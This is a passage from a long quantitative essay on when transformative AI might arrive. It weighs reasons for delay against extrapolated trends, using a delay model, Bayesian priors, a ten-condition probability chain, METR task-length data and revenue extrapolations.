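|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0.7% |
| Slowdown factor of 1.5 | 21% | 2% |
| Slowdown and a 10-year lag | 26% | 3% |
| Slowdown, lag and ban | 31% | 10% |

The 2050 baseline is close to the medians from Bio Anchors and the LEAP panel, and 2034 is Alexander's median for AGI. With the 2034 baseline, the ban accounts for most of the increase, because slowdown and lag move the median only to 2048 and few of the possible dates come near 2100. With the 2050 baseline, slowdown and lag move the median to 2072.

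How much each reason raises the probability depends on the order in which one adds them. Adding a ten-year lag to the 2050 baseline raises the probability by three points, from 11% to 14%. If one adds the slowdown first, the same lag raises it by five points, because the longer wait puts more of the possible dates shortly before 2100.

### Changing the inputs

All these inputs are round numbers stipulated to show how the model works. The spread is the easiest to check, because several forecasters have published enough of their timelines to calculate theirs. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the superforecasters of 2022 gave a median of 2060 with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120, which implies a spread of about 0.6.

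Epoch AI's collection of timelines includes Cotra's personal forecast, which gives a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2077. The later half of her distribution implies a spread of about 0.9. The same calculation gives about 1.1 for the forecasting group Samotsvety and about 1.8 for Metaculus, whose forecasters gave a 90% chance by 2193. With a spread of 1.8, even a median of 2034 leaves an 11% chance of arrival after 2100, without any added reason for delay. Forecasters who agree on the median can therefore disagree greatly about the chance of arrival after 2100.

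The next table changes one input at a time. The alternative values for the slowdown, lag, ban and missing ability come from the estimates in "Slower growth in computing power", "The time from a working system to a changed economy", "Regulation and deliberate restraint" and "Abilities that larger models may not supply".

| Change to the model | Baseline median 2050 | Baseline median 2034 |
|---|---|---|
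| No change | 31% | 10% |
| No slowdown | 20% | 8% |
| Slowdown factor of 2.4 | 49% | 15% |
| Slowdown factor of 4 | 70% | 28% |
| Lag of 3 years | 28% | 9% |
| Lag of 45 years | 62% | 22% |
| Spread of 0.6 | 23% | 7% |
| Spread of 1.2 | 36% | 15% |
| 1% chance of a ban that lasts past 2100 | 27% | 4% |
| 11% chance of a ban that lasts past 2100 | 34% | 14% |
| An extra 10% chance that a missing ability holds TAI back past 2100 | 38% | 19% |

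The baseline matters more than most of the reasons. Moving it from 2050 to 2034 cuts the probability from 31% to 10%, a larger change than removing the slowdown. With a 2034 baseline, only a very large slowdown or a very long lag raises the probability above 20%.

With a baseline of 2050, the model can produce the median Karnofsky asked for. A slowdown factor of 2.4 and a lag of 15 years, both middle estimates, put the median at about 2099. A 7% chance of a lasting ban then raises the probability of arrival after 2100 to 53%.

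That result depends on a mismatch, however, because the factor of 2.4 is for forecasts that extrapolate present growth in computing power. For Bio Anchors, slower hardware adds five to ten years, which corresponds to a factor of only about 1.2 to 1.4. If s is 1.3 for the 2050 baseline and 2.4 for the 2034 baseline, with a lag of 15 years and the same ban, the post-2100 probabilities are 29% and 17% respectively. This removes much of the gap between the two baselines' results, because the 2050 baseline already includes part of the slowdown.

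### How large each reason would have to be

Running the model backwards also shows how large a single reason must be to produce a given probability of arrival after 2100. The table lists the sizes needed for a substantial probability (20%) and an even chance (50%). Each row leaves out all other reasons.

| Reason acting alone | 20%, from 2034 | 20%, from 2050 | 50%, from 2034 | 50%, from 2050 | Estimated size |
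|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown factor | 4.3 | 1.4 | 9.3 | 3.1 | 1.5 to 4 |
| Adoption lag | 57 years | 23 years | 66 years | 50 years | 3 to 45 years |
| Ban that lasts past 2100 | 19% | 11% | 50% | 44% | 1 to 11% |
| Missing ability that lasts past 2100 | 19% | 11% | 50% | 44% | 3 to 25% |
| Interruptions of ten years each | 6 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 1 or 2 |

The estimate of one or two interruptions assumes one every 50 years, the illustrative rate used under "War, depression and a shrinking research workforce". If the median starts at 2034, no single reason comes close to moving it past 2100. A missing ability, at the upper end of its range, could produce a substantial probability of arrival after 2100, and a slowdown would fall just short of doing so.

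Starting from 2050, a modest slowdown or a lag of 23 years is enough to give a substantial probability that transformative AI will arrive after 2100. A slowdown factor of 3.1 is also within the estimated range, but it is far above the 1.2 to 1.4 that fits Bio Anchors.

In 2022, superforecasters seem to have had in mind reasons that lower the probability much more. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* put superforecasters' predictions of computing prices, spending and algorithms into Epoch AI's model of training requirements. The model gave a 53% chance of TAI by 2070, but the superforecasters themselves gave 3.75%. For specialists, the figures were 65% and 16%.

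With a spread of 0.9, the superforecasters' other reasons would have to multiply the wait by about five to close that gap. Alternatively, there would have to be a 93% chance that something blocks TAI until after 2070. The superforecasters may have thought that AI built with affordable computing would still lack some abilities, or that even capable AI would not make the economy grow fast enough. Or they may have answered the separate questions without checking that their answers were consistent. Hadshar's rerun of Cotra's model left a similar gap, so the gap isn't due to one unusual model.

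### Starting from a prior

The delay model starts from an existing forecast date, while a Bayesian calculation starts from a prior and adjusts it for evidence. A prior is the probability one gives a claim before considering that evidence. Tom Davidson's report gives a prior of 20% for AGI by 2100, and Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains how he built it.

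Davidson treats the development of AGI as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. In the simplest version, a trial is a year of research, starting with the Dartmouth conference of 1956. Laplace's rule of succession gives the next trial a probability of 1/(N + 2) after N failures, which is 1.5% after 65 failed years. But the same rule, applied in 1956, gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years.

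To avoid this, Davidson chose a lower probability f for the first trial. He based it on other ambitious research projects, on earlier transformative technologies, and on how long mathematicians took to resolve well-known conjectures. In his usual version, the probability for the next trial after N failures is

1 / (1/f + N).

An f of about 1 in 300 reproduces his central estimate for calendar years, a 4% chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036. The same formula gives an 18% chance by 2100. Five more years without AGI, from 2021 to 2025, lower that only to 17%, because someone who expected success to be rare learns little from a few failures.

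Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in total research effort and, separately, as a 1% increase in the computing power of the largest training run. A tenfold increase in computing power therefore counts as about 230 trials. Giving the three definitions equal weight, he got an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100.

A prior can already include reasons for delay. Under the computing definition, slower growth in computing power means fewer trials before 2100 and therefore a lower probability. A forecaster who has used a slow hardware trend to count the trials shouldn't apply it again as a separate reason for delay.

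Davidson acknowledged that his method leaves out how close present systems are to AGI. It also depends heavily on f, and therefore on his choice of comparable projects.

To adjust the prior, one converts it into odds and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is if TAI arrives by 2100 as if it doesn't. A 20% prior means odds of 1 to 4. If the evidence is four times as probable given arrival by 2100, the odds become 4 to 4, or a probability of 50%. The first and last rows of the table use the ends of Davidson's range.

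| Prior for arrival by 2100 | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 4 | Ratio of 6 | Ratio of 8 | Ratio of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 17% | 24% | 30% | 46% |
| 20% | 33% | 50% | 60% | 67% | 80% |
| 35% | 52% | 68% | 76% | 81% | 90% |

The commenter in Barnett's exchange with Karnofsky who preferred a ratio of about two over a ratio of about six argued that extrapolating computing power or model size is easy and often misleading. The commenter gave the example of forecasts from around 1950 that extrapolated energy consumption in the same way and failed badly.

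Moving from Davidson's 20% to the two in three that Karnofsky gives in *Forecasting transformative AI* requires multiplying the odds by eight. Reaching the LEAP experts' 80% for AGI would require multiplying them by 16. If the prior were 5%, multiplying the odds by 16 would still leave TAI more likely to arrive after 2100 than before. If the prior were 35%, doubling the odds would be enough to put the median arrival date in this century.

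The combined likelihood ratio depends largely on how many pieces of evidence are independent. Three independent observations, each twice as probable if TAI arrives this century than if it does not, give a combined ratio of eight. Growth in computing power, higher test scores and rising investment are not independent, because more investment buys more computing power, which improves the scores, and better scores attract more investment. If all three follow mainly from one trend, their combined ratio is closer to two.

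Evidence that TAI will be delayed has a likelihood ratio below one. Suppose a forecaster assigns AI progress a ratio of six, then learns that chips are improving slowly and considers that news half as probable if TAI arrives by 2100 as if it doesn't. Multiplying the two ratios gives three, and the probability of TAI by 2100 falls from 60% to 43%.

Epoch AI instead averaged timelines. In its average of model-based forecasts, Bio Anchors had a weight of 0.50 and Davidson's prior a weight of 0.28. The result was a 54% chance of TAI by 2100 and a median of 2089. Averaging suits someone who doubts both methods and can't tell which is better. But it treats the prior as an alternative to the detailed forecast, whereas a Bayesian calculation starts from the prior. A reader who thinks Bio Anchors already provides enough evidence to overcome a low prior has no reason to average the two.

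### A chain of ten conditions

In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten conditions for transformative AGI and combined them in a model, which they entered in an Open Philanthropy contest. Under their definition, people must have deployed the AGI at scale, and it must cost no more than $25 an hour, including any robot body and a share of the training cost.

They estimated the probability of each condition assuming success in the earlier ones. Multiplying the ten gives the probability of the whole chain.

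| Condition | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AGI can learn faster than people | 40% | not needed |
| Running AGI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 99% |
| Human regulation does not prevent it | 70% | 90% |
| Caution prompted by AI itself does not prevent it | 90% | 95% |
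| War does not prevent it | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not prevent it | 90% | 95% |
| Depressions do not prevent it | 95% | 98% |
| **All conditions** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

The technical conditions, in the first five rows, have a joint probability of 1.1% by 2043. Including the five social and political conditions lowers this to 0.4%. By 2100, the joint probability is 57% for the technical conditions and 41% for all ten.

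The longer deadline removes several obstacles. An AGI built in 2060 or 2070 could take decades to learn its jobs and still be ready by 2100, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders dropped the condition on learning speed. Wars, pandemics and depressions would prevent AGI by 2100 only if they left people permanently unable or unwilling to develop it, because an interruption of a few decades would still leave enough time.

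A 41% chance by 2100 leaves 59% for later or never, so this published model has a median after 2100. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders didn't present it as an argument for such a late date, though. They called transformative AGI "rather likely by 2100" and offered the 41% mainly to show that their method doesn't always produce tiny probabilities. They also gave far less justification for the 2100 figures than for the 2043 figures.

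Their median depends mostly on the cost of running AGI. If they had put the probability that this cost falls far enough at 92% instead of 75%, their total for 2100 would reach 50%. For 2043, they compared computers with the human brain, which they estimated to perform 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second. They gave an 80% chance that AGI would need computing power within four orders of magnitude of the brain's. Hardware was about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than the brain, and they expected it to improve by no more than about two orders of magnitude within 15 years.

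Running a system at 10^20 operations per second would take tens of thousands of today's AI chips. Models now complete programming tasks that take a professional a day, and they use far fewer chips than that. This suggests the central estimate is too high for at least some valuable work. It doesn't show how much computation a machine would need to do nearly every job, but a 75% probability by 2100 looks cautious.

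Readers can enter their own probabilities, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that it is hard to reach a high probability for 2043. Doubling all five technical probabilities, capped at 100%, and removing both kinds of deliberate restraint gives only about 14%. If every condition is necessary, this shows how demanding their definition is. The result is also low because the model multiplies ten probabilities. Ten conditions with a 90% chance each have a joint probability of only 35%.

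### Dependence between the conditions

Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer only if each one takes the earlier successes into account. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders illustrate the mistake of ignoring those successes with a forecast that Nate Silver made in 2015. Silver gave Donald Trump even odds at each of six stages he would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, for a total of about 2%, but Trump won it. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than one assumed at the start, so his chance at the sixth should be higher than 50%. With a 50% chance at the first stage and 80% at each of the others, the total would have been about 16%.

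Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they avoided this error. They assumed that chip factories and power stations would be built much faster in a world close to AGI than in today's. They also thought that war and regulation would become more likely, so success in some steps would make others harder.

Their estimate could still be wrong if they did not adjust the probabilities enough. Suppose the nine figures for 2100 were the probabilities of each condition, estimated without regard to the others. The chance of meeting all nine could then be anywhere from 17%, if no two conditions ever failed together, to 75%, if all the others were met whenever the least likely one was. Multiplying the figures gives 41%, which would be justified only if the conditions were independent.

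Dependence has a smaller effect in the delay model because long waits and lags add instead of multiplying. Suppose the baseline is 2034, the slowdown factor is equally likely to be 1 or 2.25, and the lag is equally likely to be zero or 20 years. If the slowdown and the lag are independent, the post-2100 probability without a ban rises from 3% in the original example to 5%. If the larger slowdown always comes with the longer lag, that probability rises to 6%.

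Replacing single guesses with a range to allow for delay also makes early dates more likely. In the same example with independent inputs, the chance of TAI by 2040 rises from 11% to 28%.

### Alternative routes and double counting

A chain of necessary steps also gives too low a probability if there is another way to reach the goal. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compare technological progress to crossing a foggy forest whose paths may be blocked by boulders. Finding many blocked paths doesn't show that the forest is impassable, because one open path is enough to cross it.

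For this reason, they described their conditions in general terms and did not assume a particular algorithm. Their main technical assumption was that AGI by 2043 would almost certainly run on transistors powered by electricity. That assumption is safer for 2043 than for 2100, because they say a different kind of computing hardware could become a substantial possibility by 2100.

Even a fairly unlikely second route would change their result for 2100. If it had an independent 16% chance of success, the probability that at least one route succeeded would be 50%. Brain emulation could be such a route, since it might work even if nobody discovered how to write the algorithms from scratch. But it would share some of the other obstacles, including war, regulation and the cost of computing, so its chance of success would not be fully independent.

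Counting a reason twice has the opposite effect and makes TAI seem later than it should. One critic of the paper thought that its 60% probability of inventing the algorithms already reflected the many ways complicated projects fail. If so, the later reductions for slow learning and high cost partly count the same failures again.

The delay model can also count a reason twice if its baseline comes from a forecaster who has already allowed for it. If the 2050 median already includes the slowdown factor of 1.5, the model should add only the lag and the ban, which gives a 20% probability of arrival after 2100. Applying the slowdown again raises this to 31%.

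Reasons can overlap with each other and with the baseline. Where regulation and reorganisation overlap, D should be the length of the whole delay, not the sum of separate estimates. Measured trends may already include some of these delays, in which case adding D to any baseline extrapolated from them would count those delays twice.

### Reasons to expect an earlier date

Every input in the worked example either delays TAI or leaves its date unchanged, because the model is built from reasons for delay. The result is therefore a poor overall forecast unless the baseline includes all the reasons TAI might arrive sooner. For example, AI systems could speed up AI research, and investors could spend more than the baseline assumes.

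The model can include a speed-up factor a by replacing s with s/a. If a is 2, the post-2100 probability falls from 31% to 14% with the 2050 baseline and from 10% to 7% with the 2034 baseline. With either baseline, a factor of about 1.7 is enough to cancel the effect of both the slowdown and the lag on the post-2100 probability. The ban then accounts for all of the remaining increase.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered such a speed-up and thought it unlikely before transformative AGI exists. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that powered them, yet British output per person never grew by more than 1% a year in the eighteenth century. Engineers have used software to design chips for decades without a visible jump in the rate at which chips improve. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also argued that willingness to spend money was the limit on AI research in 2023, since the world already had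 millions of clever people doing other things.

Companies have become much more willing to spend since then. The historical examples also involve machines that helped with one part of production, whereas AI systems could eventually do most research work. But a modest speed-up should change the forecast only if the baseline leaves it out. A forecaster whose median is 2034 probably already expects AI to contribute a lot to research, so adding a speed-up would be double counting in the other direction.

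## Reasons for delay against extrapolated trends

A baseline of 2034 makes dates after 2100 much less plausible than a baseline of 2050 does. Forecasters who give the earliest dates often extend measured trends in AI. Whether the reasons for delay outweigh those trends depends on what each trend measures and how far ahead forecasters can safely extend it.

### Task lengths and capability scores

METR's time horizon, the length of task that the best models complete half the time, has the steepest curve. It has recently doubled about every four months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports a time horizon of 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR tested in March 2026. If that rate continues, the time horizon would reach a working year by mid-2028 and a 40-year career by 2030. For career-length tasks to stay out of reach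 until 2100, the doubling time would have to average six years, 18 times as long as now.

METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, has estimated 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models, but Ramez Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that Todd inferred this from a different measure.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none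 of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The time-horizon scale is uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. METR's estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023, is 3.5 minutes, so some of the rapid growth that followed came from an easy part of the scale. The unevenness doesn't explain the growth since models passed 30 minutes.

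*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, gives a reason to expect slower growth soon. Companies have been spending a growing share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. They could multiply this spending without multiplying the whole budget while the share was small, but once the share is large, the spending can grow only as fast as the budget does.

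According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 167 in September 2026 and had risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success, so 14 points a year means a doubling about every four months. The index and time-horizon trends are consistent, but no score on the index corresponds to TAI. At the present rate, the best model would score 300 in about 2036, and nobody knows whether a model with that score could run a factory.

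Progress at Anthropic has recently been faster than this trend. The rough doubling in speed that METR found is a factor of 1.9 since October 2025 on the company's own version of the index (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), notes that this finding depends partly on unreleased models. Public models alone could show a single jump followed by the old pace.

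METR thinks AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but considers that figure very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists some of METR's other caveats. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress within 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

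Naam's main evidence against the trends comes from work inside AI companies. Models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. Estimates based on the capability index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A 33-fold gap is only five doublings, or 20 months at the present pace.

Naam also found that between June and October, the length of real tasks that models could do at OpenAI grew much more slowly than METR's trend implies, and this finding matters more for a date after 2100. Career-length tasks are 18 doublings up from 16 minutes, so if each doubling took four years, models could not do them until 2100. A few months of data from one company are not enough to tell whether growth will be that slow.

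### When the choice of curve decides the date

Erdil prefers to extrapolate revenue, because no test measures how much remote work AI can automate. In his essay for Epoch AI, he estimates that people who could work remotely earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide, and he asks when the chipmaker NVIDIA's revenue would reach that figure. NVIDIA reports its revenue every quarter, and that revenue covers chips bought by AI laboratories and by other companies.

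Extrapolating NVIDIA's revenue at a constant percentage growth rate gives full automation of remote work seven to eight years after April 2025. But since early 2023, its annualized revenue had risen linearly, by about $20 billion each quarter. Extending that trend gives a wait of centuries, about 250 years by simple division. Erdil rejects this result as clearly too pessimistic because he expects AI to enlarge the economy that pays for the chips.

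He prefers a curve between linear and exponential growth, on which the percentage growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. With linear growth, it would fall by half. If revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year, it would take about 26 years to reach the target on his curve and seven years with exponential growth.

He expects some slowdown because of the history of the internet. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. Adjusted for inflation, it has doubled at most twice since then.

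Since Erdil wrote, NVIDIA's revenue has grown faster than Erdil's straight line. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026) reports growth of 106% in a year. Annualized revenue rose from about $187 billion to $385 billion, whereas Erdil's line would have added only $80 billion. Yet the new figures are still consistent with almost any date. Revenue will reach $20 trillion in early 2032 if it keeps growing by 106% a year, but not until about 2125 if it keeps rising by $198 billion a year.

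The target is uncertain too. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the wages, the target would fall to $2 trillion, which even the linear trend would reach in 2034. Remote work is only part of the economy, so reaching the target would not necessarily mean TAI had arrived.

One measure Erdil mentions, labour's share of American income, has changed so slowly that extending its trend puts automation a century or more away. But that share might hardly change until machines can replace most workers, so its stability is weak evidence that automation is far off.

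World economic growth gives equally inconsistent answers. Output has grown by about 3% a year in recent decades. At that rate, the world economy in 2100 would be nine times as large as today, and TAI would never arrive. Karnofsky's argument that naive extrapolation points to a new mode of growth this century depends on a much longer record, in which growth sped up as the economy expanded. If the growth rate rises in proportion to output, it climbs from 3% to 30% in

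1/0.03 − 1/0.30 = 30 years,

which puts explosive growth in 2056. In the mid-1960s, however, world output was growing by about 5% a year, and the same calculation would have predicted 30% growth by the early 1980s. Growth slowed down instead.

### How far ahead a trend can be trusted

A commenter replying to Barnett warned that computing trends could fail as mid-century energy forecasts had. The American record supports this warning. US energy use roughly doubled between 1950 and 1973, but has grown by no more than about a third in the half century since. Extending the earlier trend from 1973 would have predicted three or four times as much energy use today as there actually is.

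The American economy nevertheless more than tripled over the same half century, because people produced more with each unit of energy. If computing power follows the same pattern as energy use, its growth could slow sharply while better software keeps improving AI. The broken energy trend therefore gives more reason to doubt extrapolations of computing power than to expect AI progress to stall.

One failure also doesn't show how often trends break. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested this on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many chemicals. For each past year with enough data, it forecast later costs from the average change over the previous five years. It then compared these 6,391 forecasts, which reached up to 20 years ahead, with the actual costs.

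In their model, the logarithm of cost changes by a steady average amount each year, plus a random surprise. Surprises accumulate, so a bad year isn't automatically made up later. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m yearly changes, the standard deviation of the error is

K × √(A / (1 + θ²)), where A = −2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m).

K is the size of a typical yearly surprise, and θ measures how much of it carries over into the next year. A θ of 0.63 fitted the forecast errors well. In the last bracket, the term τ accounts for the surprises still to come. The term τ²/m is there because the average rate is only an estimate, and the effect of a small error in it grows with every year of the forecast.

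Suppose someone in 2026 forecasts the cost of a transistor in 2100, 74 years ahead. Farmer and Lafond's data contain 37 yearly changes, with an average fall of 0.50 in the natural logarithm of cost and a K of 0.24. The last bracket is then 74 + 148 = 222, and the 148, two-thirds of the total, comes from not knowing the true rate. The standard deviation is 4.9, so a cost two standard deviations from the central forecast would be about 18,000 times higher or lower.

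That range, though wide, amounts to only about 20 years of progress because transistors improve so quickly. At its slow end, transistors in 2100 would cost what the central forecast expected them to cost in 2080.

AI trends have much shorter records. METR's, for example, begins in 2019. The transistor also improved unusually smoothly. Farmer and Lafond found a relation between how fast a technology improves and how volatile its progress is, which implies yearly surprises about two-thirds larger than the transistor's for a technology improving at that speed. The table gives two standard deviations of error, converted into years of average progress.

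| Forecast for | Transistor, 37 yearly changes | Transistor, 7 yearly changes | Typical technology improving as fast, 7 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2034 | 4 years | 5 years | 9 years |
| 2050 | 8 years | 13 years | 22 years |
| 2100 | 20 years | 37 years | 62 years |

The formula is less accurate for short records, so the last two columns are rough, but ordinary errors of this kind would not move a forecast from 2034 to after 2100. A delay that long would require a lasting slowdown in progress, or a mistake about what the measured quantity means for the economy.

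Farmer and Lafond's tests include some changes in the rate of improvement, because several of their technologies had them. But they tested forecasts only up to 20 years ahead, so a 74-year forecast assumes the formula holds far outside that range. At the longer horizons they did test, progress was slightly slower than forecast. They also excluded 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, so their results cover only technologies with a record of improvement.

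Trends that agree may all be wrong together. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time with forecasts based on how much of a product firms have made. When one method was far off, the other was usually off by a similar amount in the same direction. Agreement between METR's task lengths and the capability index likewise adds little confidence, because both depend on the same models and the same growth in computing power.

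### Weighing a reason against a trend

Three questions help to decide how much a reason for delay should change a forecast based on a trend:

- **Does the trend already contain it?** If progress was this fast despite an obstacle, subtracting for the obstacle again counts it twice.
- **Does it slow the measured quantity, or the step from that quantity to TAI?** Future measurements can reveal a slowdown in the quantity. They can't reveal an obstacle that comes after it, so a trend that stays on course is no evidence against such an obstacle.
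- **Is it larger than the extrapolation's own error?** A smaller delay should still move the median, because it pushes in one direction. But it can't by itself overturn the forecast, and it would be hard to detect afterwards.

The table applies these questions to each reason, using the sizes estimated in earlier sections and the errors for a seven-year record.

| Reason | Already in the trend? | What it slows | Size compared with the error |
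|---|---|---|---|
| Slower growth in computing power | Partly | The measured quantity | About 20 years from a baseline of 2040, against an error of 8 to 14 |
| Missing abilities | Not in task lengths | The step to TAI | Could exceed any error |
| Adoption lag | Partly in revenue, not in task lengths | The step to TAI | About 15 years, against 5 to 9 from a baseline of 2034 |
| Regulation and bans | Only present rules | Either | Rules are close to the error, but a lasting ban would exceed it |
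| War and depression | In long-run growth, hardly in AI trends | Mostly the measured quantity | 5 to 15 years, close to the error |
| Falling population | No | The measured quantity | Little effect before the 2050s |

Computing power grows through falling hardware prices and rising spending. Hardware prices were already falling slowly while METR measured rapid progress, so its trend reflects that obstacle. It doesn't reflect an end to rapid growth in spending, which hasn't happened yet. Such a slowdown would also affect the revenue trend. Erdil notes that AI revenue per chip had stayed at about $10,000 a year since ChatGPT appeared, so the industry's revenue had grown only because companies installed more chips.

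Of the reasons for delay, missing abilities are the hardest to test with present trends. METR's task-length curve could continue for another decade and still show mainly that AI is good at software tasks with checkable answers. The new judgement tasks are more informative. The case for a lasting gap weakens if models' scores on them rise along with task lengths, and strengthens if task lengths reach months and METR's staff still find no use for AI-designed tests.

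A forecast based on the task lengths METR measures needs an adoption lag added, because METR can test a model before any firm has reorganised to use it. Adding the whole lag to a forecast based on AI companies' revenue would count part of it twice, since that revenue grows only as customers find uses for the products. NVIDIA's revenue reflects adoption less directly, because its customers also buy chips to meet demand they expect.

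Regulation causes a long delay only if it slows the trend's growth. In the comments on Barnett's post *Updating my AI timelines* (2022), one participant saw a more than 10% chance of controls that would cut the largest developers' effective computing power, which counts both hardware and better software, by over 99%. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, roughly its present pace, a one-time cut of 99% causes a delay of only two years. Another commenter estimated that a worldwide tax doubling the price of AI chips would cause a delay of only months. For a longer delay, controls would also have to keep later growth slow, perhaps by leaving researchers too little hardware for experiments.

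The possibility of war or depression is a reason to expect delay against some trends but not others. The long record of world growth includes two world wars and the Great Depression, so a forecast based on it already allows for events of that size. A forecast based on METR's record doesn't allow for a war that stops the production of advanced chips, because that record includes a pandemic but no such war.

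### Whether the reasons prove too much

A reader of Barnett's 2021 essay objected that his reasons would apply to almost any technology, including self-driving cars, 3D printing, reusable rockets, smartphones and virtual-reality headsets. The reader added that someone could have made the same argument about AI 40 years earlier. An argument that transformative AI is 50 years away gives a date of 2031 if made in 1981 and 2071 if made in 2021, so the date depends only on when someone makes the argument.

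Most of the technologies on the list did take decades, so the list is less damaging than it looks. IBM sold a touchscreen smartphone in 1994, but most American adults didn't own a smartphone until about 2013. Engineers were 3D printing in the 1980s and building virtual-reality headsets in the 1960s, and neither technology has yet changed everyday life much. Barnett's reasons therefore predict the right kind of delay for these technologies, but not its length, and the essay doesn't derive the figure of 50 years from them.

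Barnett replied that he assumed current forecasts had left these reasons out, and that he would have no complaint if forecasters had considered them and still expected TAI soon. His assumption was partly right, since Cotra's model leaves out interruptions and the AI Impacts surveys leave out adoption. But another reader, who accepted deployment lag and regulation as reasons for delay, said the Bio Anchors dates already allowed for them to some extent.

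The first reader also listed many reasons to expect TAI earlier, and thought it unclear which list was stronger. The reasons for earlier arrival now include a measured acceleration at Anthropic, to which the same three questions apply. Part of the acceleration may be Anthropic catching up with its rivals, as Naam suggests, in which case the trend for the best models already includes that part. If the acceleration were new, spread to the whole industry and halved the remaining wait, TAI would arrive four years earlier than a baseline of 2034, a difference within the extrapolation's error, or 12 years earlier than a baseline of 2050.

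Even if the reasons to expect a speed-up and a delay were equally strong, their effects on the chance of arrival after 2100 wouldn't cancel out, because a delay can be any length but a speed-up can't remove more than the remaining wait. In the delay model with a baseline median of 2050, making the wait equally likely to be half or twice as long raises the chance of arrival after 2100 from 11% to 17% without changing the median.

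### Barnett's later forecast

By December 2022, Barnett had moved his median for TAI to 2047, with 2035 as the most likely single year. He defined TAI as world output growing by more than 30% in a year, or an event of similar importance. In *Updating my AI timelines*, he wrote that he had expected language models to struggle with long chains of reasoning, in which one mistake can ruin the result. Using ChatGPT persuaded him that this difficulty was a much weaker barrier than he had thought. He attributed his surprise to his own earlier ignorance rather than to major new abilities in the model.

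He had also underestimated how much models would improve with size and how quickly companies might spend $10 billion to $100 billion on training. He wrote that he should perhaps have trusted his own forecasting model, which predicted human-level language models by 2030. A newer forecasting model gave a median of 2037 for TAI. In this case, extrapolation had worked better for him than his intuition about obstacles.

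A reader with much longer timelines replied that AI tools would not be able to do any task effectively on their own by 2024, and complained that they couldn't get a GPT model to order a USB stick online. In early 2026, METR found that a model completed 16-hour software tasks half the time. The reader also thought there was a significant chance that transformative AI would never arrive, which these results can't rule out.

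Barnett still thought other forecasters underrated regulation, but he cut his estimate of the delay from 20 years to between 3 and 10. Leaving aside coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that he was fundamentally wrong, he would have bet weakly on TAI before 2039. These considerations moved his median back about eight years, to 2047. If the time until TAI followed the delay model's lognormal curve, with that median and a peak in 2035, the chance of TAI after 2100 would be about 8%. It could be higher given the 15% chance that he was fundamentally wrong.
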